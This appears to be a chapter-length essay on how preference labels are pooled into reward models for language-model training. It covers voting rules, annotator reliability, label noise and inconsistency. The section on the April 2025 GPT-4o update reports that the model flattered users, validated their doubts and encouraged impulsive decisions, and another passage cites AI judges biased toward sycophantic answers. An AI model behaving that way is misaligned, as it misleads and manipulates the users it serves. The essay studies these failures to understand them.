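This supports the claim that developers should know which rule they are using. Developers can use the theory to see what they give up with each rule, but they still have to decide what matters most. The analogy between elections and language models is also imperfect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of responses and changes as developers collect data.

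### The same votes give the same result

In the dosage and tone cases, the same three-to-two majority chose the unsafe dose and the cheerful greeting. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and a maximal lottery all select the majority's choice in both cases, and a variance-aware model fitted to the labels gives both cases the same average gap and spread. A rule that protects the worst-off group requires information about how strongly each side feels. That information might help if the dissenters had noticed the dose and were alarmed by it, but three people who are sure the dose is safe may feel just as strongly.

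Giving each annotator a personal reward model would give three of them the unsafe dose, even though the same method seems ideal for greetings, where three would get cheerful ones and two would get neutral ones.

A jury might do better if the developer chose pharmacists to answer medical questions. But her choice of jurors, not the voting rule, would then distinguish the cases, and she would have made that choice because she already regarded the dose as a matter of knowledge. If the same five jurors cast the same votes in each case, any given voting rule would still produce the same result.

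Ge and colleagues describe the standard statistical approach as treating labels as noisy estimates of one true score. They prefer to judge rules by axioms because people may have legitimate differences in values. The statistical approach suits the dosage case and the axioms suit the tone case, but with either approach the developer decides what kind of disagreement she has before looking at the votes.

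If all five annotators chose the unsafe dose, Pareto optimality would require the reward model to score it higher. List gives a similar example in which two men both prefer to duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea.

The two cases are treated alike because of neutrality, a condition that seems fair. It requires a rule to treat the options equally, so that if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that is neutral, accepts every combination of votes, treats voters equally and responds to changes in their votes. List notes that departures from neutrality can sometimes be justified, as when a court presumes a defendant innocent. A developer who scores the safe response higher despite the three votes against it also departs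 from neutrality, and her reason comes from the packet.

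## When does pooling remove mistakes?

Pooling can correct mistakes when the annotators are all trying to get the same thing right. If two annotators each misread a dose, but in different comparisons, the rest of the group outvotes each of them. Overruling the minority counts as correction in this case because the labels are judged against the truth, and the majority is only evidence of it. Condorcet worked out the conditions under which a majority is good evidence.

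### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a question with a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. It assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and that chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If voters do worse than chance, a larger group makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

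| Chance that each annotator is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

The 68% is the sum of the chances that three, four or five annotators are right (34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%). It averages over every way the five might vote, and a narrow result deserves less confidence. If the two answers were equally likely to be right beforehand, each vote from an annotator who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen answer by 1.5, and opposing votes cancel. A three-to-two split therefore leaves one net vote and a 60% chance that the majority is right, the same as asking one person. A unanimous vote would give 88%. So even on Condorcet's assumptions, the three votes for the unsafe dose were weak evidence.

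Annotators can also differ in reliability. List notes that when these differences are known, the most accurate rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's chance of being right. An annotator who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of about 0.41. A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time gets 2.94, enough to outvote seven of the 60% annotators. Someone who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so her vote counts in favour of the answer she rejected.

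Independence is harder to secure. List explains that if everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the group is no more reliable than a few independent people. Five annotators who check the dose on the same mistaken website in effect cast one vote. He also reports Franz Dietrich's argument that nobody can have evidence for both of Condorcet's assumptions at once, even when both are true. The dosage case suggests why. Errors look independent only after we hold fixed whatever might mislead everybody, such as a reassuring tone, and then we can no longer assume that people do better than chance on this particular question.

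If annotators vote for the museum greeting they prefer, the theorem doesn't apply, because there is no right answer for the majority to find. It would apply if the developer asked them which greeting most users prefer.

### Voting rules as estimates of a true ranking

The economist H. Peyton Young extended this reasoning to rankings in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988). He assumed that the options have a true order, and that a voter who compares any two orders them correctly with some probability above one half, independently each time. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the true order is the ranking that would make the actual votes most probable. It is also the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons.

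In the earlier example, 60% of annotators ranked three responses A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. Ten annotators would give 30 pairwise comparisons. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 22 of them, and the next-best ranking (B, A, C) agrees with 20. If annotators are right 60% of the time, the votes are 2.25 times as probable under the first ranking as under the second. Young's method therefore puts A first, although the pooled Bradley–Terry model put B first.

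Young also showed that the answer can change if we only want to know which option is best. When voters are barely better than chance, the option most likely to be best is the Borda winner. With ten annotators who are right 60% of the time, A has about a 61% chance of being the best response. At 51% accuracy, B is slightly more likely to be best, at 38% to A's 36%. So which voting rule is the best estimator depends on how reliable the annotators are, and we may not be able to tell that from the votes alone.

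On this reading, a cycle of majorities shows that at least one majority is mistaken, because a true ranking can't contain a cycle. With three options, the method reverses the narrowest majority. If the cycle came from differences in taste, the same calculation would still produce a ranking, but there would be no true ranking for it to estimate.

### Estimating who is reliable

A developer rarely knows each annotator's accuracy. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed how to estimate it without an answer key in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Their example came from medicine, where several anaesthetists had assessed the same patients' fitness for an anaesthetic. For preference labels, the method works as follows:

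1. Take the share of votes for each response as a provisional probability that it is the better one.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these provisional answers, and estimate how often she picks the first response when the second is better, and the reverse.
3. Recalculate the probability for each pair, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

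Suppose the method estimates from hundreds of other comparisons that the two dissenters in the dosage case are 90% accurate and the other three are 60% accurate. Each of the three votes for the warm response then multiplies its odds of being better by 1.5, for a total factor of about 3.4. The two votes against it each divide those odds by 9, for a total factor of 81. Starting from even odds, the warm response ends up with a 4% chance of being better, so the method overturns the majority.

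This is the most useful form of pooling, and it needs only labels. But it needs several labels on each pair, and most of InstructGPT's training data didn't have them. It also measures an annotator's reliability by agreement with the group. If we swapped the right and wrong answers on every pair and changed each annotator's accuracy from 90% to 10%, or from 60% to 40%, the same labels would be just as probable. The method reaches the original solution instead of the swapped one only because it starts from the majority's labels.

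With greetings, the method would mark down anyone with a minority taste, which is the problem that NUTMEG tries to address.

### Training on labels that may be wrong

Another approach keeps the labels and changes the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for Direct Preference Optimization, and the same formula works for a reward model. It assumes that chance reverses each label with a known probability ε:

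corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose response A is better than B, the model scores it 0.85 higher, and the label error rate ε is 20%. Without errors, the loss would be 0.36. The corrected loss is 0.07 when the recorded label favours A and 1.49 when it favours B. Since 80% of labels favour A, the corrected loss averages 0.36, the same as without errors. At an ε of 50%, the denominator is zero because the labels carry no information.

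The formula can widen the score gap between answers when annotators disagree. If 60% of annotators prefer A, ordinary training aims for a predicted probability of 60% and a score gap of 0.41. With ε at 20%, the corrected loss aims for 67% and a gap of 0.69, because it treats some of the minority votes as accidental. If annotators make independent slips, this restores the confidence that the slips had reduced. In the dosage case, though, it would raise the unsafe answer's score further above the safe one's, and in the tone case it would treat some real preferences for a neutral greeting as errors.

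Purely random errors may matter less when there are many labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated annotators sampled their labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. Performance followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, though the researchers suspect that training needs more comparisons before the noise averages out.

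Such tests depend on what counts as noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reversing the labels on a random share of pairs as a standard way to imitate labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random reversals imitate misclicks fairly well but subjective labels poorly, because subjective labels may follow an annotator's tastes as regularly as correct labels follow the facts.

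### How much of the data is wrong?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report a much wider range:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
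| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, a software library that flags a label when a model trained on similar data confidently predicts a different one. Nobody checked the flagged responses, so the figures show how hard the labels are to predict rather than how many are mistaken. HH-RLHF comes from the Anthropic project that let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so some of its 39% may reflect different interpretations of those words. Its annotators also compared two responses, while the method uses a separate label for each. If a weak response is labeled good because it beat a worse one, a model could contradict that label even though nobody made a mistake.

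Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, uses the estimate to decide how much data to ignore. It turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions, favoring matches where the texts are similar and the label fits the score. If Cleanlab has flagged 20% of the labels, SelectiveRM leaves the worst-fitting 20% unmatched, trains on the rest, and repeats the matching as the scores change.

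This works if similar texts deserve similar scores. But two answers about a painkiller may differ in only one digit, and the safe one should score far higher. Pan and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, that their assumption may fail when errors form a pattern that resembles good data.

To test the method, the researchers reversed labels in datasets where Cleanlab had found few problems, then measured how well the reward model predicted the labels they hadn't reversed. On HelpSteer, its mean squared error was 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training, so the method evidently recovers from errors the researchers added. The test can't reveal errors that were already in HelpSteer, because the researchers treated the original labels as correct.

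### Mistakes that annotators share

Suppose that annotators tend to mistake length for thoroughness. In 70% of comparisons this does no harm, and each annotator is right 80% of the time. In the other 30%, the worse response is longer, and each annotator is right only 20% of the time. Each annotator's overall accuracy is therefore 62%, above the 50% that Condorcet's jury theorem requires. If errors were independent, a majority of 101 annotators would be right about 99% of the time. Here the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more annotators doesn't help, because the majority is almost always wrong when the worse response is longer.

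Dawid and Skene's method makes the problem worse. If one more annotator joined this large group and checked every answer, so that she was always right, the method would rate her as the least reliable. She would agree with the majority in only 70% of comparisons, while a typical colleague agrees with it in 80%, sharing its mistakes as well as its correct answers. SelectiveRM could also discard her labels because they don't fit the pattern in the others' labels.

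*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that patterned errors are harder to handle than random ones. The researchers reversed labels in Anthropic's data, either at random or according to the length of the responses. When they reversed at least 20% of labels according to length, a method that explicitly models noise did worse than ordinary Direct Preference Optimization. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change in the model could overturn, declined more gradually. Unlike the researchers, a developer with a real dataset doesn't know which labels are wrong, and it is a separate question whether she could detect a shared bias from the labels.

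Replacing annotators with AI judges doesn't make errors independent. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found AI judges are systematically biased toward long and sycophantic answers. Pooling many verdicts from one model would not remove its bias.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

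According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a response. An update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

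Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called the release "the wrong call".

More votes of the same kind would not have helped if many users liked being agreed with. But those users may not have been mistaken. A thumbs-up may accurately report that someone enjoyed an answer, as the label for the cheerful greeting did. OpenAI's error was to treat such reports as evidence that the answers were good. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also appeals to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Long-term satisfaction still depends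 on what users want, whereas the Model Spec can be a reason to mark down an answer even if users would go on enjoying it.

The episode is imperfect evidence about pooled approval. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The testers' concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests.

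### Borrowing trust from a small set of labels

A developer who suspects a shared bias can collect a few trusted labels and use them to adjust the rest. Frankel and colleagues build on prediction-powered inference, which makes this kind of adjustment to cheap AI labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 200 comparisons, the judge prefers the longer answer 72% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The judge's bias is about 12 points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 58%.

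With only 200 human labels, the 12-point figure is uncertain, so *ABC-Align* applies only part of the correction during training. This leaves some of the judge's bias in place but makes learning steadier. *ABC-Align* applies more of the correction when the judge seems more biased or when there are more human labels.

In *CleanRM*, a successor to SelectiveRM, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to noisy feedback on single responses. They accept that error rates generally can't be determined from noisy labels alone, especially when some responses are more likely to be mislabeled than others. They train a model to estimate how often each response would be labeled bad if it were good, and good if it were bad. They adjust these estimates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar texts, then train the reward model with a version of the corrected loss described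 above.

The guarantee holds only if the two error rates add up to less than 100%. It would fail, for example, if a reassuring tone led people to approve 70% of unsafe answers and curtness led them to reject 40% of safe ones, because the rates would total 110%.

In the experiments, the trusted labels made up 5% of the training data. On HelpSteer, CleanRM accounted for about 34% of the variation in the test labels, compared with 29% for the best competing method, while ordinary training did worse than always predicting the average. But the trusted labels were the datasets' original ratings, left unchanged while the researchers corrupted the other 95%. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 produced those ratings. The results show that a small uncorrupted sample helps to correct for simulated corruption, but they don't show how a developer would obtain one.

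Pan and colleagues suggest expert audits or repeated annotation. Repeated annotation is another form of pooling, so it removes independent mistakes but keeps shared biases. An expert can do better if she has information the annotators lacked. A pharmacist with the packet in front of her deserves trust about the dose, and anyone can check her answer by reading the packet. The human labels in *ABC-Align* are the standard for a different reason, which is that the aim is to match what people prefer, even though other methods treat the same kind of label as noise to remove.

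One of CleanRM's own examples shows what happens without such a check. It compares a response that offers practical help with one that offers empathy. CleanRM says that neither quality is always more important, yet its example treats practical help as the "true preference" and a vote for empathy as noise. In the tone case, a developer could make the same choice without noticing. If the people who supplied her trusted 5% happened to prefer neutral greetings, CleanRM would learn to treat other annotators' approval of cheerful ones as an error and correct it throughout the dataset.

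## Can a mistake be told apart from a difference in preference?

CleanRM can mistake a taste for an error because the two can leave identical labels. Suppose that 100 annotators each compare two responses once, and 70 choose response A. At least three explanations fit this result:

- Everyone leans towards A but answers unreliably, so each annotator would choose A about 70% of the time.
- 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, and all of them would answer the same way next week.
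- 70 people chose A because it was longer, and they would take their votes back if they realised that length had swayed them.

If the annotators are unreliable, the developer should probably score A well above B. If they have firm tastes that differ, she might offer different responses to different users. If the majority preferred A because of its length, the 30 annotators who preferred B may be the better guide.

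*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on training AI judges to predict how divided people are, gives the formula behind this ambiguity. The share of annotators who choose A is the average of their individual probabilities of choosing A. That average is 0.7 if every annotator has a 0.7 probability of choosing A, and also if 70% always choose A and the rest never do.

Asking annotators to label the same pair again can distinguish random mistakes from firm preferences. An annotator who randomly chooses A 70% of the time will give the same answer twice with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, whereas one with a firm preference will always repeat their answer. But annotators who always mistake the longer response for the better one will also repeat their answers, so further rounds of labels can't distinguish their mistake from a firm preference.

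Real annotators are often less than firm. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about their users, had participants repeat 75 comparisons in a later session. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences. (Participants could also answer "about the same", so not every change was a reversal.)

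Even repeated labels need interpreting, because different patterns of preference can produce the same agreement rate. If we ignore ties, we would see 68% agreement if everyone leaned 80/20 towards one response, or if 36% of the answers came from firm preferences and the rest from coin tosses.

Forcing people to choose can produce the same split. If 40 annotators prefer A and the other 60 can't tell which response is better, about half of the 60 will pick A at random, and the total will again be about 70. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous two-way choices reveal only which response is ahead and by how much, not whether the split comes from lasting differences between people or from forced choices. A developer therefore can't use this data alone to justify removing noise, personalising the system or having it decline to pick a winner.

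*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that methods that minimise an average loss, as Bradley–Terry training does, cannot reliably estimate how much preferences vary between people if the data doesn't include information about who supplied each label. This holds even with unlimited data. Recording who gave each label, repeating some comparisons and allowing ties would all help with this estimate, but none of them would reveal a bias that the majority shares.

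### Why behaviour doesn't reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that more labels alone would not be enough to tell mistakes from preferences. They imagine an observer who can predict what a person will do in every situation. The observer wants to divide this behaviour into two parts: the person's reward function, which represents what she values, and her planner, which turns those values into choices and includes all her biases and errors.

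The trouble is that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Three extreme explanations always work:

- She values nothing, and everything she does is a reflex.
- She values exactly what she does at each moment and never makes a mistake.
- She values the opposite of what she does and gets it wrong every time.

All three explanations predict that an annotator will pick the warm response with the unsafe dose, as does the sensible explanation that she wanted a safe answer and misjudged this one. More observation can't distinguish between them because they make the same predictions about everything she will ever do. An AI system that guessed wrong could do serious harm by her standards. Whatever the system does, its shortfall will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

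When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three extreme explanations are barely longer than this description, because each only adds a short instruction to it, such as "and this is exactly what she wants". The sensible explanation also has to specify which of her habits are biases, and they argue that this makes it longer.

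We can't even tell from simplicity whether she is for or against something. If we take the sensible explanation and reverse both her values and how her planner responds to values, the two changes cancel. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is almost as short, but in it she wants the opposite. These results are not fully rigorous, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that the results hold for reasonable languages, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

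They compare the problem to Hume's point that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. To infer a person's values from behaviour, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the person's values or errors that can't be learned from observation.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that annotators usually choose the response they value more, and that their errors are random and become rarer as the difference in value grows. This rules out an annotator who always picks the response she likes least. But it also means that the model treats any systematic bias as a preference. If long answers consistently mislead people into choosing them, the fitted reward will favor length. Other researchers have built particular biases into their models, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated people's values alongside them. This works only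 after someone has decided that favoring immediate rewards is a bias rather than a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often call one another irrational and often agree about it, which suggests that they already share some of the assumptions needed to tell a mistake from a preference. In the dosage case, we need to assume only that the user wants to avoid harm. In the tone case, calling the cheerful votes a bias would just be siding with the neutral ones. Length falls between the two, because some people want long answers and others only mistake length for thoroughness.

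### What annotators believe about the AI

Someone who picks the slower, more careful of two clips of a self-driving car may value caution, or may doubt that the car can drive fast safely. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect people's labels. They randomly assigned participants to see a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All showed legal driving, but one clip in each pair was faster and the other left more room for error.

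Participants who had seen the crash favoured the careful clips more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Participants who saw no video didn't differ significantly from either group. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. They used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the result may not apply to less confident ones.

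The videos were assigned at random, so the groups presumably cared about safety equally at the start. Someone who had only the labels might have concluded that one group was more cautious by nature. The experiment separates beliefs from values by changing what people know, which collecting more labels from the same people would not have done. It still assumes that watching a crash changes what people believe about the car and not how much they mind crashing, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

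Dandekar and colleagues also say an annotator should hold whichever belief leads to labels that train the best system. In their example, one route runs along a cliff edge and another goes the long way round. A perfect driver should take the cliff road, but an annotator who prefers it because she expects perfect driving may train an imperfect car to take that road and go over the edge.

In a simulation on a grid with a goal and two cliffs, the AI made a fixed share of its moves at random. When half its moves were random, simulated annotators who knew this produced a better-performing system than annotators who assumed it would never make a mistake, with average scores of −7.36 and −8.45. When a tenth of its moves were random, the annotators who assumed no mistakes produced the better system, with an average score of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for those who knew the true rate.

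A label based on a false belief about the AI, like one based on a false belief about a drug dose, can be corrected without changing the annotator's values. The researchers suggest telling annotators about a system's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of labelling. The study was about driving, but the same question may arise with chatbots. Two annotators who care equally about safety might disagree about whether a chatbot should state a dose or send the user to a pharmacist, because only one of them trusts it with numbers.

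### Labels from people with no opinion

Both sides of a 70/30 split may also include people who have no preference to report. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels. Its main ideas come from survey research and psychology.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to policy questions were almost unrelated to the answers they had given to the same questions months earlier. He called these answers non-attitudes. People who hold no opinion often reply anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

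Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. This is why people can choose differently when the same treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. People also sometimes choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that such changes happen because people hold a range of considerations on a subject and answer from whichever ones are prominent when asked.

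Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels and ratings into four types, and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | The answer changes when the same item returns | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever stood out at the time | The answer changes with the wording | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
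| Measurement artifact | A problem with the task, such as careless reading or an unclear criterion | High marks for an obvious failure, or groups that read a criterion differently | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | The answer survives the tests | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

The tests all measure consistency. Researchers can show annotators the same item again after a delay, reword it, or reverse the order of the two responses being compared. They can also check whether someone takes a similar position on several items that involve the same value. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues count a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent, because it is larger than the typical shift in an annotator's own ratings. They acknowledge that other projects may need a different threshold.

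A basic check, in which annotators label 5% of their comparisons twice, would add $250 to the $5,000 budget of a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each. It would identify annotators who answer almost at random, but it couldn't show whether someone had no opinion or an opinion that depended on the moment.

### How often do people contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues applied their tests to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers looked for cases where one person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart. They report a rate of about 20% for PRISM (136 pairs) and 36% for PluriHarms (240 of 673). In an appendix, they use a much larger pool of PRISM pairs and report a rate of 55%.

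These numbers are too high as a measure of how often people contradict themselves. The researchers matched the PRISM pairs by the similarity of their prompts, and the annotator rated the same response twice in only 65 of the 136 pairs. Someone who gives two answers to the same question different scores may just think one is better.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. In one of these pairs, one prompt asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other about gaining the trust of teenagers aged 14 to 16. The four pairs account for 392 of the 673 comparisons. In about 106 of those 392, the annotator saw a large difference in the direction the researchers expected, which should not count as a contradiction.

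The three pairs judged equivalent give a cleaner test. Annotators rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of these gaps, since PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. One reactor prompt asks how to increase the reaction rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for maximum power output, so an annotator may have read the second as a question about running a plant.

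For PRISM, the researchers narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the same person had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt twice. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of these pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

In their clearest example of a non-attitude, an annotator rated a chatbot's friendly offer of help in reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the reply might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. In one of the artifacts, the annotator gave 47 one time and 1 the other to a reply that only repeated the user's words.

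All 44 cases were in the sample because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the percentages, including the 57% for non-attitudes, describe only inconsistent ratings, not preference labels in general. Ghafouri and colleagues say that they can't estimate how common each type is overall.

The classification also depends partly on the researchers' own view of what people could care about. They counted all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and small talk as non-attitudes because they had decided that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about such exchanges. That rule would work poorly in the tone case, since an annotator who chooses the cheerful museum greeting every time has a preference, however trivial the subject. PRISM participants rated replies within conversations, so someone who scored the same "You're welcome" 100 and later 50 may have received better advice before the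 first one.

### When a consistency filter changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases. This could change what a chatbot refuses if its developer relies on such verdicts. But the filter measures consistency within themes, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than by repeating prompts. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random sets of her ratings. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings within a theme are as scattered as ratings picked at random.

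A high ratio may mean that an annotator has no settled view of the theme, or that she draws finer distinctions within it. Suppose one annotator gives every prompt about self-harm a score near 90, while another gives 10 to a question about prevention and 95 to a request for methods. The second will tend to look less consistent, although many people would consider her the better judge.

The less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgements make the results more permissive. But removing people whose average ratings differ also removes a point of view. If permissive annotators rate prompts case by case while strict ones condemn whole topics, filtering favours one side of a disagreement about values, even though it is presented as quality control. The developer would need repeated items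 to tell which explanation is right.

Some verdicts would have changed no matter what the filter measured. The simulation in the appendix drew five annotators at a time and labeled a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50, so verdicts on prompts near the cut-off could easily change. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators reversed 17 verdicts, compared with 11 for the less consistent half.

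Age, education, politics and psychological traits did little to predict which annotators would be inconsistent, so a developer can't avoid inconsistent ratings by recruiting different people. The theme of the prompts mattered more than who rated them. This suggests checking which prompts produce inconsistent ratings before looking for bad annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels in this way would produce a better reward model. They accept that systems trained on ordinary preference data work well in practice. They suggest that the flaws may be harmless in typical use, or that the tests used to evaluate these systems have the same flaws.

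### Consistent and still mistaken

An annotator who wrongly believes that the higher dose is safe will probably choose the warm response again next month, whatever order the responses come in. She passes every consistency test, but her label is still wrong. A colleague who reads the packet between the two sessions will change her answer, and this would be counted as an inconsistency even though she has corrected a mistake. Repeating items works best when nothing relevant changes between sessions, and even then it shows only whether an answer is stable.

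As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, consistency tests also can't detect annotators who understand the question differently. In the dosage case, someone who reads "helpful" as "supportive" will choose the warm response every time. Her preference is real and steady, but she is answering a different question from her colleague, who chose the accurate response. If the developer treats their disagreement as a difference in taste and trains a personal reward model for each of them, the models will differ because the annotators read "helpful" differently.

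Survey researchers have other methods for finding such differences. One is to look for items that two groups answer differently even after matching people on their answers to the rest of the survey. Another is to interview annotators about how they understood the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that definitions don't remove the problem, because people can interpret a definition differently too.

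Patterns in an annotator's work may help distinguish mistakes from preferences. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets in which four people had labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label. In one, the annotators judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the other, they rated how close the sentences were in meaning. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the four had written an annotation, after removing as much of the sentences' own content as they could.

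On the first dataset, the classifier was right 57.3% of the time from a single annotation and 96.4% from an average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. The annotators also differed in their labels. One was the most likely to say that neither relation held, and another found the most contradictions. The researchers shuffled the annotators' names among the explanations for each item 5,000 times, and writing style differed much more between the real annotators than between the shuffled ones.

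This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as random error, at least for these eight people. It is weaker evidence of stable standards, because the classifier could use habits such as writing long explanations or quoting the sentences. The tasks also didn't involve preferences between chatbot responses. Chen and colleagues' method isn't meant to decide who is right, because when they train language models to imitate one annotator, they treat the other three annotators' answers as equally valid.

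Still, 50 explanations from one annotator could show a developer how she interprets the word "helpful", which a single label can't. She might keep mentioning kindness, for example. Whether that interpretation is a mistake depends on the developer's instructions. She has misapplied them if they defined a helpful response as one that gives the user correct information, but she has followed them if they left the word open, as Anthropic's did in 2022.

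## Do labels get better when annotators give reasons, reflect or deliberate?

A developer can check an annotator's explanations against the instructions, but the annotator can also review her own explanations. If she withdraws a label after thinking it over, nobody has imposed a different taste on her. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of this kind of rethinking in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

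Rawls started from considered judgements, which people make when nothing is likely to distort their thinking. He set aside verdicts given hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or by people who stand to gain from the answer. By the same reasoning, an annotator who rushes through the dosage comparison at the end of a shift hasn't yet made a considered judgement.

She then looks for principles that fit her considered judgements. If a principle and a judgement conflict, she may change either one. Suppose she notices that she usually prefers shorter answers and adopts this as a rule, then sees a short answer about a painkiller that omits the daily limit. She can keep to the rule and choose the short answer, or amend the rule to favour shorter answers only when they contain everything the user needs. Hume's method corrects a bad critic by applying an accepted principle to a case the critic got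 wrong, while Rawls also allows the case to change the principle.

The process stops when her principles and judgements agree and she knows which principles support which judgements. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. It may not last, because a new case or argument can upset it. Rawls also left open whether different people would reach the same equilibrium. In the tone case, one annotator might settle on cheerful greetings and another on neutral ones, each with principles that support the choice.

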